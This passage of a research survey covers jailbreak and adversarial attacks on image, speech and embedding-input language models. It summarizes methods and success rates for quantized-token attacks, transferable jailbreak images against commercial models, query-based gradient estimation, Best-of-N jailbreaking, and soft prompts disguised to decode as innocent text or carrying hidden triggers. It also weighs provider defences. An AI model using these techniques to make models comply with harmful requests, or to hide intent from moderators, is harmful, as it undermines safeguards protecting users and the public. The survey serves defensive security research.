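Training against changes of 4 levels lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two points and recovered most of the accuracy lost to the weaker attack. Training against larger changes reduced ordinary accuracy much more, and beyond 12 levels the classifier got worse in every column. The chat model also recovered only partly. With the encoder trained at 8 levels, it answered 47.1 percent of questions correctly under the 2-level attack, and its accuracy without an attack fell from 66.9 to 59.1 percent.

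Rounding to the codebook helped once retraining had made the encoder stable, which the codebook had not done by itself. After the retraining, the low-compute attack almost never changed any of TiTok's tokens.

Causing a harmful reply also differs from causing a wrong label. An attacker can spoil a classification with any of many wrong answers, while a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of answer from a model trained to avoid it. The closest Bhagwatkar and colleagues came to a jailbreak was making the chat model caption ordinary photographs with sentences they had chosen, such as a request to transfer money to an account. Such a caption could hurt someone who trusted it, but they show only three examples and give no success rate. The attack also supplied the exact words and did not have to get past a refusal.

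### Speech tokens

Studies that jailbreak models with discrete speech tokens do measure harmful replies. SpeechGPT quantizes each short frame of a recording to the nearest of *K* cluster centers, which blocks gradients. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) gets around this by splitting the attack in two. It first searches for a sequence of audio tokens that makes the model likely to comply, much as a text attack searches for words. It then uses gradients to shape a sound whose frames fall nearest to the chosen centers. This second stage needs only the distance from each frame's vector to the centers, so no gradient has to pass through the quantization.

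According to a judge model, SpeechGPT gave harmful replies to 60.3 percent of the requests under the attack, compared with 5.3 percent when the requests were plainly spoken. Reading GCG's suffixes aloud reached only 17.0 percent. On two models that take in continuous audio features, Kang and colleagues reached 88.4 percent (Qwen2-Audio) and 75.1 percent (LLaMA-Omni). SpeechGPT's lower figure may reflect its use of tokens, but the models also differ in their training, and Kang and colleagues prefer that explanation. LLaMA-Omni also complied with more than half of the requests before any attack. *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) describes a similar method for SpeechGPT. The method adds a short run of tokens to a harmful spoken request, improves them by greedy search, and turns the result back into sound.

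*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a speech tokenizer's output before and after rounding. The researchers altered recordings so that several speech encoders would misrepresent them, then tested the recordings on StableToken, a tokenizer that was designed to withstand noise and was not among those encoders. A small language model had to recognize spoken commands from StableToken's output. The attack lowered the model's score from 96.7 to 35.0 with the unrounded vectors and from 91.0 to 27.9 with the rounded ones. These are drops of about 62 and 63 points, so rounding gave no protection.

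The attack changed 99.9 percent of the tokens in S3Tokenizer, which it did have access to. Random noise of the same energy changed 56 percent.

Even an attack that uses the straight-through estimator can make rounding look safer than it is. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) passed recordings through audio codecs, which round sound to codebook entries and then rebuild it, before the speech recognizer Whisper transcribed them. An attack made Whisper get about 77 percent of words wrong without a codec. When a codec was added, an attack that used the straight-through estimator left the error rate at about 7 percent, close to the 5 percent for clean speech.

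Prescott and colleagues then replaced the rounding with an average of codebook entries, weighted by their closeness to the vector, during optimization only. They gradually lowered the temperature so that the average approached true rounding. This attack caused far more errors when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks, even though they tested the finished recordings with the real codec. The method closely resembles the one-hot shortcut for Chameleon, except that Rando and colleagues held the temperature at 6. Lowering it gradually might have reduced the gap between 71.3 and 47.5 percent, though nobody seems to have tried this on Chameleon.

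Ordinary audio compression, which happens before the audio reaches the model, supports a similar conclusion. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2-Audio output chosen sentences, such as a confirmation of a bank transfer. When they altered the sound wave directly, at most 26 percent of their attacks survived compression with Opus, a common format for calls and voice messages. When they instead altered the continuous vectors inside a separate codec and converted the result back to sound, 80 to 88 percent survived at normal quality. The same recordings almost always failed after compression with AAC, another common format, so attackers may have to tailor an attack to the particular compression used.

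### The effect of a finite codebook

A codebook greatly reduces how much an attacker can send, but not by enough to rule out jailbreaks. At 16 bits per number, the 1,024 vectors that enter Chameleon's quantizer hold about 4.2 million bits. With the one-hot shortcut, each token is one of 16,384, or 14 bits, so at most 14,336 bits come out. That is still about 45 times as many as in a 20-token text suffix, and GCG got harmful replies to most of the requests with a suffix of that length.

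The codebook also removes every vector that lies between its entries. The complete failure of the embedding shortcut shows that this blocks some attacks. However, an attacker can search for combinations of entries that work and then find pixels or sounds that produce them. The continuous input makes this second step easier, because distances to the codebook entries change smoothly even though the tokens do not. Some token sequences may not be reachable from any input, but the successful attacks on Chameleon and SpeechGPT show that enough harmful ones are.

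A cleaner test would train the same chat model twice, with and without the quantizer, and attack each version with the method that works best against it. None of these experiments did this. The closest is the comparison of Chameleon with its shortcut on and off, where the real tokenizer cut the success of the better image attack by 24 points. However, that attack was not designed to survive the rounding.

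## What an attacker can do without the model's weights

Nearly all the attacks described so far, including those on Chameleon and the speech models, used the target model's weights. Most people who use a commercial model can only query it, so they can't compute its gradients. They can still build an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one, or send the closed model many inputs and learn from its replies. Continuous inputs are easier to attack mainly because gradients work on them, so this advantage may shrink or disappear for an attacker without gradients.

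### Image jailbreaks that worked on one model only

Transfer is the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was built on. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer, and GCG suffixes computed on open models had worked on commercial chatbots. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, therefore had good reason to expect the same of images. They studied more than 40 open models that accept images, and looked for a single image that would make a model comply with any harmful request. Their loss adds up over requests *n* and attacked models *m*:

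*L*(*x*) = −Σₙ Σₘ log pₘ(*y*ₙ | *q*ₙ, *x*)

Here *x* is the image, *q*ₙ a harmful request and *y*ₙ a harmful reply to it.

Gradient descent against a single model always found an image that worked, in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. These images failed on every other model, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, and the resulting image worked on all eight but on no other model.

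Attack images transferred only between near copies. Four of the models shared the same starting weights and much of their training data. An image built on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the model it was built for. Further training weakened the effect. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the same model scored about 40 percent under the attack and 30 percent without it. Attacks built on eight near copies transferred almost completely to a ninth, but not at all if the ninth had gone through an extra training stage for its projector.

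An attacker rarely has eight near copies of a commercial model. But Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find transferable images and don't claim that none exist. An image that works for every request is also harder to find than one made for a single request.

### Why vectors may not transfer

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Two models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same input, but they need not use the same internal vectors. An attack on the input should therefore carry over from one model to the other, but an attack on the vectors should not.

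They proved this for a very simple network. It turns an input *x* into a vector φ(*x*) of *H* numbers, and its output is *w* · φ(*x*), where *w* is a fixed list of weights. Take any invertible matrix *Q* and build a second network with

φ′(*x*) = *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and *w*′ = *Q*ᵀ*w*

The matrices cancel, since *w*′ · φ′(*x*) = *w* · *QQ*⁻¹φ(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*). Both networks give the same output for every input, so any change to *x* affects their outputs equally. But if an attacker adds a vector δ to the internal representation, the first network's output changes by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · (*Q*δ). These changes are equal for every δ only if *w*ᵀ*Q* = *w*ᵀ, which an arbitrary *Q* generally does not satisfy.

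Suppose *H* is 2 and *w* is (1, 0). The best attack on the first network adds δ = (1, 0), which raises its output by 1. If *Q* rotates vectors by 90 degrees, *Q*δ is (0, 1), so the second network's output doesn't change.

Gupta and colleagues then let *Q* be a random rotation or reflection. For the attack that does the most harm to the first network, the share of the harm that reaches the second is the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*. This share is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero, and half of these attacks push the second network in the wrong direction. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

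√(2/(π*H*))

For *H* = 4,096, the vector length in Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 1.2 percent of the effect carries over. This average falls in proportion to 1/√*H*, although the paper states that the harm falls exponentially as *H* grows. The chance of a large transfer does fall exponentially, and at *H* = 4,096 the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is below three in a billion.

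The result depends on the attacker not knowing *Q*. An attacker who knew it could send *Q*⁻¹δ and cause the full harm. Real models also differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the 1.2 percent figure illustrates the problem but isn't a prediction of how well a real attack would transfer.

In their language model tests, they optimized soft prompts of 80 vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests, then placed them unchanged in front of requests to other models with the same vector length. They attacked eight models, five times each. The prompts mostly did not increase harmful replies from other models. However, depending on the random seed, many also worked poorly on the model they were built for, which may partly explain why they had little effect on others.

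Text attacks transferred better in the same study. Gupta and colleagues computed GCG suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, without any image, and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100 percent and appeared to be higher on models built on the same language model as the attacked pair.

Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved versions along the way, which gave them 13 models. Many soft prompts built for one version worked just as well on another. The internal vectors of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently trained models. However, some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, a measure that compares the overall arrangement of a set of vectors and ignores rotations. Such pairs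 closely resemble the two networks in the proof, whose vectors have the same arrangement but point in different directions.

Images fit this theory less well, because every model receives the same pixels. Gupta and colleagues argue that each model's projector produces such distinctive vectors that an image acts more like a change to the model's internals. When they optimized the projector's output vectors instead of the pixels, the attacks did transfer. An embedding interface would let an attacker skip the projector in the same way, but the attacker would still need an open model similar enough to the closed one.

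### Images that make commercial models see the wrong thing

Several papers since March 2025 seem to contradict these failures, reporting images that transfer to commercial models at high rates. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates of over 90 percent on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) (an MLLM is a multimodal large language model) shows examples from eight commercial models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports rates of 69.2 percent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 percent on Claude 4.7. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single perturbation that works on many different images.

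In these papers, an attack succeeds when the model describes a picture that the attacker chose instead of the one a person would see. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, ran the most recent large test. They altered a source picture *x* so that several open vision encoders, *f*ₘ, would give it nearly the same vectors as a target picture:

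minimize Σₘ *D*ₘ(*f*ₘ(*x* + δ), *f*ₘ(*x*_target)), with no entry of δ larger than 16/255

*D*ₘ measures the distance between the two outputs. Jia and colleagues then asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o compared this description with the commercial model's description of the target, and a similarity of 0.5 or more counted as success. The average success rate was 75.0 percent on six commercial models. On five newer ones, tested in August 2026, it was 66.7 percent, ranging from 55.7 percent on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2 percent on Gemini 3.7 Flash. In a smaller test, compressing the pictures as JPEG files reduced the success rate only from 85.5 to 80.3 percent. The method from the March 2025 paper averaged 34.8 percent on the same six models, so a method's high success rate on one generation of models may fall on later ones.

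None of these attacks had to overcome a model's refusals. To make a model describe the wrong picture, an attack only has to fool the vision encoder, and different encoders apparently represent pictures similarly enough for the attack to transfer between models. A third party could use such an image to mislead a shopping agent or get past a content filter, but the results don't show that a malicious user could obtain dangerous instructions.

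### Images that make commercial models comply

Two papers from 2026 do measure harmful replies. In one, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues optimized a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B. Their loss rewarded any reply with roughly the right meaning, not just one exact wording. Without constraints, the image worked on 63 percent of AdvBench requests on that model but only 2 percent on the newer Qwen2.5-VL. They then randomly moved, rotated and resized the image during optimization, kept its colors away from extreme values, and penalized sharp differences between neighboring pixels. Success on Qwen2.5-VL rose to 36 percent, and the finished image contained shapes that looked like letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that models trained to read text in pictures respond to such shapes in similar ways. If so, the image transferred partly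 because it had become more like text.

On three small commercial models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), the image attack succeeded on an average of 32.3 percent of requests, compared with 20.0 percent without an attack. The researchers left out the most harmful requests, partly to make the providers less likely to block them. The attack also reworded each request and told the model how to begin its reply. On four open models, similar wording without the image raised the average success rate on AdvBench from about 6 to 26 percent, so some of the 12-point gain on the commercial models may have come from the text.

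Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, report higher rates on larger models. They found two jailbreak images, *x*₁ and *x*₂, on an open model and joined them with a curve:

*x*(*u*) = (1 − *u*)²*x*₁ + 2*u*(1 − *u*)*x*_c + *u*²*x*₂, for *u* between 0 and 1

They then optimized *x*_c, which bends the curve, until images all along it worked. On Qwen3-VL-8B, all 21 images sampled from the curve succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 from a straight line between the same endpoints. Jailbreak images can therefore form connected regions, and blocking the known ones would leave many others nearby.

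Zhang and colleagues attacked a closed model by training small classifiers to predict whether it would answer and whether its answer would be harmful, then using these predictions to steer the curve. The classifiers learn from the closed model's replies to earlier jailbreak images, so the method combines transfer with queries. The queries probably matter a lot, since in a test between open models, removing the classifier that predicts refusals cut success on one target from 70 to 39 percent.

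The table gives success rates in percent on the two commercial models. FigStep is a simple attack that puts the harmful request as text in the image and needs no gradients.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6, FigStep | GPT-5.6, optimized image | Gemini 3.1 Pro, FigStep | Gemini 3.1 Pro, optimized image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 27.7 | 59.8 | 32.0 | 65.6 |
| Legal opinion | 25.5 | 56.1 | 15.4 | 41.7 |
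| Malware | 18.6 | 44.5 | 17.3 | 44.3 |
| Hate speech | 9.7 | 27.1 | 8.6 | 31.7 |
| Illegal activity | 4.5 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 29.9 |
| Average of all 13 types | 17.3 | 41.9 | 19.7 | 47.1 |

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often these two models comply with plain typed requests, and a model might answer many questions about finance or law without any attack. The figures for illegal activity and malware are therefore better evidence that the images overcame refusals. These results don't necessarily conflict with FAR.AI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, because FAR.AI looked for reliable help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, while Zhang and colleagues counted any reply that their judge model rated harmful. Attack images now transfer to at least some commercial models and get them to comply with harmful requests, which Schaeffer and colleagues could not achieve even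 between open models in 2024.

### Estimating gradients from replies

An attacker who doesn't want to depend on transfer can measure how the closed model itself responds. If the service reports how probable a chosen reply is, two queries are enough to measure the slope of the loss along one direction *u*:

slope ≈ [*L*(*x* + *hu*) − *L*(*x* − *hu*)] / 2*h*

Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, chose a random direction *u*, used the slope to adjust an image, and repeated this with new directions for up to 50,000 runs of the model. They tested three older open models and judged 83 of 100 attacks successful on InstructBLIP, 73 on LLaVA and 60 on MiniGPT-4. The optimization took 10 to 30 hours on one graphics processor.

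The search needs so many runs because one random direction reveals little about the gradient. In an image with 150,528 values, the formula for random rotations gives a cosine of only about 0.002 on average between a random direction and the gradient. *Zer0-Jack* (Chen, Wang and Wei, 2024) reduced the error by working on one patch of 32 by 32 pixels at a time, about 2 percent of the image. Its attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 was 98.2 percent, about as high as with true gradients. The paper used images because estimated gradients are too inaccurate for picking tokens, so continuous inputs keep some of their advantage in this kind of search.

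Both methods may fail against commercial services because they require the probability of a reply the attacker chose, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that services often reveal only limited information about these probabilities. They include GPT-4o only as a demonstration and report no success rate. Without probabilities, an attacker has to judge progress from the replies alone. If the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of opening its reply agreeably, the attacker could not realistically collect enough replies to detect a change that doubled that chance.

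Image files also limit how small a change an attacker can test. Guan and colleagues used a step size of *h* = 0.0001. If color values run from 0 to 1, one level in an ordinary 8-bit file is 0.0039, about 39 times as large, so rounding would usually make both test images identical. An attacker could take larger steps and accept a rougher estimate. An embedding interface that accepted 32-bit numbers would remove this limit.

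### Soft prompts without gradients

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, had already shown how a customer could train a soft prompt through an embedding interface. They looked for

*z*\* = the *z* for which *L*(*f*(*Az* + *p*₀; *X*), *Y*) is smallest

*X* is a set of texts, *Y* their correct labels and *f* the model. The starting prompt *p*₀ has 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. That makes 51,200 numbers, far too many to search without gradients, so the search changes only the 500 numbers in *z*, and a fixed random matrix *A* expands them to 51,200. This can work because adapting a large model to a task often requires changes in only a few hundred directions.

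The search method, CMA-ES, is an evolutionary algorithm. In each round, it draws 20 candidates for *z* from a normal distribution, scores them, and moves and reshapes the distribution to favor the best ones.

Sun and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large, an older model that fills in missing words, with 16 labeled examples for each class. Across seven tasks, black-box tuning averaged 73.0, compared with 62.6 for handwritten prompts and 63.5 for soft prompts trained with gradients. The gradient result looks too low to be a fair comparison. On one sentiment task, the gradient-trained prompts scored 68.2 and the handwritten ones 79.8, and Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient training overfitted the few examples. Retraining the whole model averaged 78.9. Black-box tuning beat that average only when it started from a prompt already trained on a related task, which it did for three of the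 seven tasks.

The search called the model 8,000 times and scored every training example on each call. A two-class task has 32 training examples, so the search scored 256,000 texts in total, the same as the number of trial inputs GCG uses for one suffix. If a service charged per text, the method would cost much more than the number of calls suggests.

An attacker could use the same search with a different target, replacing the correct labels with an agreeable opening to the model's reply to a harmful request. With a single request, 8,000 calls would test only 8,000 inputs. Sun and colleagues' results can't show whether this would be enough, because RoBERTa answers classification questions and has no refusals to overcome. Their search also did much worse when it used only whether answers were correct and not how probable they were. An attacker who sees only refusals would have even less information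 to guide the search.

Adding random noise to the embeddings doesn't have this problem, because the attacker keeps trying until a reply is harmful. Dubey and colleagues succeeded with this method, which is the most direct evidence that an embedding interface would help an attacker who can only query the model. However, they tested only small open models, some with hardly any defenses.

### One method through text, images and sound

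Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, used a similar approach on commercial models and compared types of input directly. They made random variations of a harmful request and sent them until one worked. For text, they scrambled letters, changed capitalization and altered characters. For images, they wrote the request in random fonts, colors and positions. For sound, they changed the speed, pitch and volume of a spoken request and added noise or music. They checked by hand every reply that a judge model had marked as harmful.

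The table gives the percentage of 159 requests that eventually worked, with up to 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and sound.

| Model | Text | Images | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 56 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 33 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 25 | 59 |

Image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks on every model. The extra attempts given to text don't explain the gap, because text attacks still reached a success rate of 87 percent on GPT-4o with 7,200 attempts. On Gemini, the success rate for audio attacks was about 10 percentage points higher than for text. The audio figure for GPT-4o comes from its separate real-time voice service.

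This comparison reverses the usual order of images and text, but it mostly tests how well safety training holds up when the same request arrives in an unusual form. It doesn't test whether small steps help an attacker, because the method never uses one attempt to improve the next. All the models date from 2024, and developers have since made jailbreaks harder to find, so the gaps between the columns may also have changed.

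The success rate followed a regular pattern as the number of attempts, *N*, grew:

−log(success rate) = *aN*⁻ᵇ

The constants *a* and *b* differ by model. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on half the requests with 100 text attempts, which cost $9. A curve through that point and the 89 percent success rate at 10,000 attempts would reach about 95 percent at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict success rates at the full number of attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

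Attackers can also combine varied text with other techniques. When Hughes and colleagues placed many examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the varied text, the attack reached a 74 percent success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 274 attempts instead of 6,000.

### Public and private weights

The risk of an embedding interface depends heavily on whether the model's weights are public. If they are, attackers can train vectors on their own copy, as customers can, and send them to the provider unchanged. Both copies use the same internal vectors, so there is no unknown *Q* and the attack should lose little, apart from any effect of the provider's own instructions and filters. The attacker may need only one query for each harmful request, so a limit on queries would hardly matter. Yang and colleagues' argument that vectors need not make a model leak more doesn't apply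 here, because it assumes the attacker can only query the model.

Many companies fine-tune a public model and keep the new weights private. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that soft prompts computed on the public original could still work on such a model. Longer training might weaken them, as it weakened Schaeffer and colleagues' images, but a provider shouldn't assume that secret weights protect its model from vector attacks.

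If the provider's model is unrelated to any public model, soft prompts trained on other models will probably fail, and the attacker has to search by querying the provider's model. The table compares what these searches require.

| Search | Input | What the service must reveal | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Soft prompt | Scores for the possible answers | 8,000 for each task |
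| Guan and colleagues | Image | Probability of chosen replies | Up to 50,000 for a reusable image |
| Hughes and colleagues | Text, image or sound | Only the reply | Up to 10,000 for each request |

Rate limits alone would not stop these searches. At one query every five seconds, 8,000 queries take about 11 hours and 50,000 take about three days. Hiding probabilities would hinder attackers more, because the searches through soft prompts and images depend on them. Suspending accounts that keep sending harmful requests would also help, since a search for a jailbreak usually repeats the same request thousands of times. However, an attacker might train a soft prompt on mild requests that attract little attention and then use it on serious ones. Universal vectors trained with gradients did work on new requests on Llama 2, but those requests were of the same kind as the training requests.

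## Whether a provider can inspect and secure vector inputs

A provider can suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests only if it can recognize those requests. A moderator can read a typed prompt, but a soft prompt of 20 vectors for an 8-billion-parameter model is a list of about 82,000 numbers. A customer could use those numbers to weaken the model's refusals or to encode the whole request.

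Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (2023) that soft prompts occupy different regions of embedding space from natural language, so interpreting them as text may be misleading. They argued that attackers might exploit this to manipulate deployed models.

### Decoding to the nearest tokens

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with its nearest token. This recovers the exact text when a customer sends unmodified rows of the embedding matrix, but trained vectors usually decode to gibberish. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a soft prompt that made Gemma 3 4B answer concisely. The tokens nearest to its vectors included "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine similarity of only about 0.09.

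Gibberish would at least make a moderator suspicious. In *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), the decoded text was readable but had nothing to do with what the vectors did. Khashabi and colleagues picked a text, looked up its embeddings *E*, and trained a soft prompt *P* of the same length, *n*, to minimize

(loss on the task) + γ‖*P* − *E*‖² / *n*

The second term keeps the vectors close to the chosen text. The experiments used GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, five classification tasks, and 62 chosen texts, which were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences. On four of the tasks, the decoded text shared at least 94 percent of its words with the chosen text on average, while accuracy was at most 2 percent lower than with an unconstrained soft prompt. With one soft prompt, the model rated film reviews about as well as usual, even though the prompt decoded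 to a line of computer code.

This is possible because all the vectors in a region share the same nearest token, yet the network can respond very differently to them. The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models. On one task, it reduced accuracy by 1.2 percent in the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2 percent in the largest. Only very short prompts, of about four tokens, were hard to disguise. Soft prompts that decoded to a correct description of their task did no better than those that decoded to irrelevant text.

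GPT-2 is old and these tasks were harmless, but Li and colleagues jailbroke newer models with adjusted requests that still decoded to their original words. Those words were plainly harmful, so a moderator would have caught them. Neither group tried to make a jailbreak decode to innocent text, though their results suggest that an attacker could.

A provider could discard the vectors and run the decoded text instead, so that the model received what the moderator read. But Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that this loses all the improvement from the soft prompt. They also searched over tokens with a reward for readable prompts. On film reviews, accuracy with five-token prompts fell from 81 to 71 percent, and the resulting prompt, "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", was still unreadable.

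### Translating soft prompts into words

A model that can follow a soft prompt may also be able to describe it. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) tested this with the InSPEcT method, which runs the model on the soft prompt and copies its internal vectors from one layer into a second run. The prompt for the second run lists descriptions of several tasks and ends with blank positions for the copied vectors, and the model then writes a description of the soft prompt. The descriptions were often accurate, especially for soft prompts that were longer or performed well.

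InSPEcT also revealed some biases that soft prompts had picked up in training. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts on a dataset in which certain words happened to be correlated with certain answers. When those words appeared in InSPEcT's description of a soft prompt, the model's answers also tended to show the corresponding bias. However, the researchers tested only classification tasks, and some descriptions were unclear.

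*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) describes training a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to translate soft prompts into text, using 539 tasks with written instructions. On new tasks, the translations were given to the original model as ordinary prompts. They scored about 32 percent as high as the soft prompts, compared with 13 percent for InSPEcT's descriptions. The original written instructions did only somewhat better than the translations, which means that much of the gap comes from what task instructions leave out.

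The omissions matter for safety. Kongsomjit and colleagues note that their translator conveys what the task is but not how the soft prompt makes the model do it. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a soft prompt that ranks job applicants and discriminates against a minority. A translation such as "Rank these applicants by merit" would describe the task but omit the discrimination. Translations can also be fluent but wrong. Kongsomjit and colleagues' translator described a soft prompt for rating film reviews as one for spotting invitations and retweets.

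The method that best recovered hidden instructions relied on training data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) told a model to love a particular animal and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They trained a soft prompt to predict those numbers, asked the model to repeat its instructions, and kept the sentences that best predicted the data. The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while GCG and other direct searches over text never did.

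Without that check, the model often gave a generic instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant". A provider that receives only vectors has no training data to check against. It could generate replies with the soft prompt and look for a text that predicts them, but it would miss any behavior too rare to appear in those replies.

Translating vectors into text is even harder with images. In *Your Model Already Knows*, the vision-language model usually described its vectors as the blank space from which their training had started. The researchers' indirect method produced instructions that scored 12.5 on object detection, but the same method scored 12.2 without the vectors, so on average the vectors contributed almost nothing to the text.

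Customers could train soft prompts that are easier to describe. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes training the vectors inside phrases such as "Be ___" instead of placing them before the user's message. When asked about a conciseness prompt trained this way, the model answered "Be concise", but it answered "Rewrite" for the ordinary version. But when the prompt was trained to produce an unusual literary style, the model sometimes invented the names of people to imitate. These tests covered three behaviors on one small model.

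An ordinary soft prompt for replying in Spanish also made the model describe the prompt in Spanish. Since the vectors affect the description as well as the task, an attacker should be able to train a soft prompt that the model describes as harmless. Tarasov and colleagues used one vector to make a model print an average of 1,438 chosen tokens, which is enough for a false description. None of these translation methods has been tested on soft prompts trained to produce one.

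A provider could use a separate model to read its main model's activations, the internal vectors at each layer. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained together at Anthropic, one to turn an activation into text and the other to reconstruct the activation from that text.

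Natural language autoencoders also produce false claims about the input, at a rate that does not fall with training, according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026). In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed extensions that let the method use several layers and positions and that reduce its false claims, but found that long training could hurt performance on some audits. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can fail to detect particular concepts.

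Soft prompts may be especially hard for such tools because they produce unusual activations. In a middle layer, a standard tool for breaking activations into concepts had about 50 times as much reconstruction error on the harmless conciseness prompt as on random tokens.

### Limits on length, norm and distance

A provider can check the shape and total size of vectors without understanding what they mean, and NVIDIA already restricts both. A length limit also caps the number of bits an attacker controls. But Schwinn and colleagues jailbroke Llama 2 on more than half of their harmful requests with a single vector, so a limit strict enough to stop attacks would prevent customers from using vectors.

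A provider could limit the norm ‖*v*‖, or length, of each input vector, which would exclude extreme values that no token would produce. This limit would not exclude the attacks of Li and colleagues, which stayed close to real embeddings. It could also block customers who want to attach their own image encoder, since image vectors usually have far larger norms than text vectors.

The provider could also measure how far each vector is from the embedding matrix, whose rows are *w*ₖ, and accept it only if

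min over *k* of ‖*v* − *w*ₖ‖ ≤ *r*

At *r* = 0, the test accepts only ordinary tokens, and a larger *r* admits more inputs. Bailey and colleagues' finding suggests that the test would reject many harmless soft prompts, because ordinary training does not keep vectors near real words. Attackers and honest customers can both add a penalty that keeps them close, and honest customers would lose only a little accuracy if the results of Khashabi and colleagues carry over to newer models. The test would then separate people who knew about the limit from people who did not.

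Distance is more useful for spotting copied turn markers. In chat requests, vLLM itself adds the markers that separate turns and inserts the customer's vectors between them. A customer who knows the embedding matrix could include a marker's row among the vectors to imitate the start of a new turn. Comparing every vector with the marker rows would catch exact copies, but a slightly altered copy might still work.

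### Testing a soft prompt before use

If customers store a soft prompt and reuse it, as Yang and colleagues propose, the provider can test the vectors before activating them. It would combine them with harmful requests and with examples of the task the customer says they are for. If the vectors cause misbehavior on a share *q* of requests, the chance that *N* independent tests all miss it is

(1 − *q*)ᴺ

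Such testing works well against vectors that remove refusals in general. The universal vectors of Schwinn and colleagues succeeded on at least 67 percent of new requests. At that rate, ten harmful test requests would all miss the problem about one time in 65,000. But if the vectors take effect only when the request contains a secret phrase, *q* may be one in a million, and even 10,000 tests would miss the problem 99 percent of the time.

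Soft prompts can carry such triggers. *SWAP* (2025) describes a watermark that uses a trigger to prove who owns a soft prompt for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

The closest evidence on testing comes from fine-tuned models. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), AI agents examined these models and their training data. With false alarms held to 1 percent, the agents caught every type of attack at least some of the time, and in one case they identified the exact trigger. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), auditors checked models for a hidden political bias. Direct questioning raised suspicion in every test of the biased models, but also in 30 percent of tests of the clean one. It worked much less well when the bias depended on a trigger.

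A provider could therefore ask customers for their training data as well as their vectors, but it could not easily confirm that the vectors came from that data unless it did the training itself. It also cannot test vectors in advance if they change with every request, such as those from a customer's own image encoder.

### Checking replies, and the same checks for images and sound

A classifier that checks the model's replies works equally well whether the input is text, images, sound or vectors, because it doesn't need to interpret the input. It can block recognizable weapon instructions regardless of what caused the model to write them.

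However, a classifier that checks the model's replies has less information when the input is unreadable. The reply "Yes, use the second one" might be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. A soft prompt might also make the model reply in a code that the customer can translate and the classifier can't. If a soft prompt made the model discriminate when ranking job applicants, no single reply would look wrong. The provider would have to compare many rankings, which requires knowing something about the applicants.

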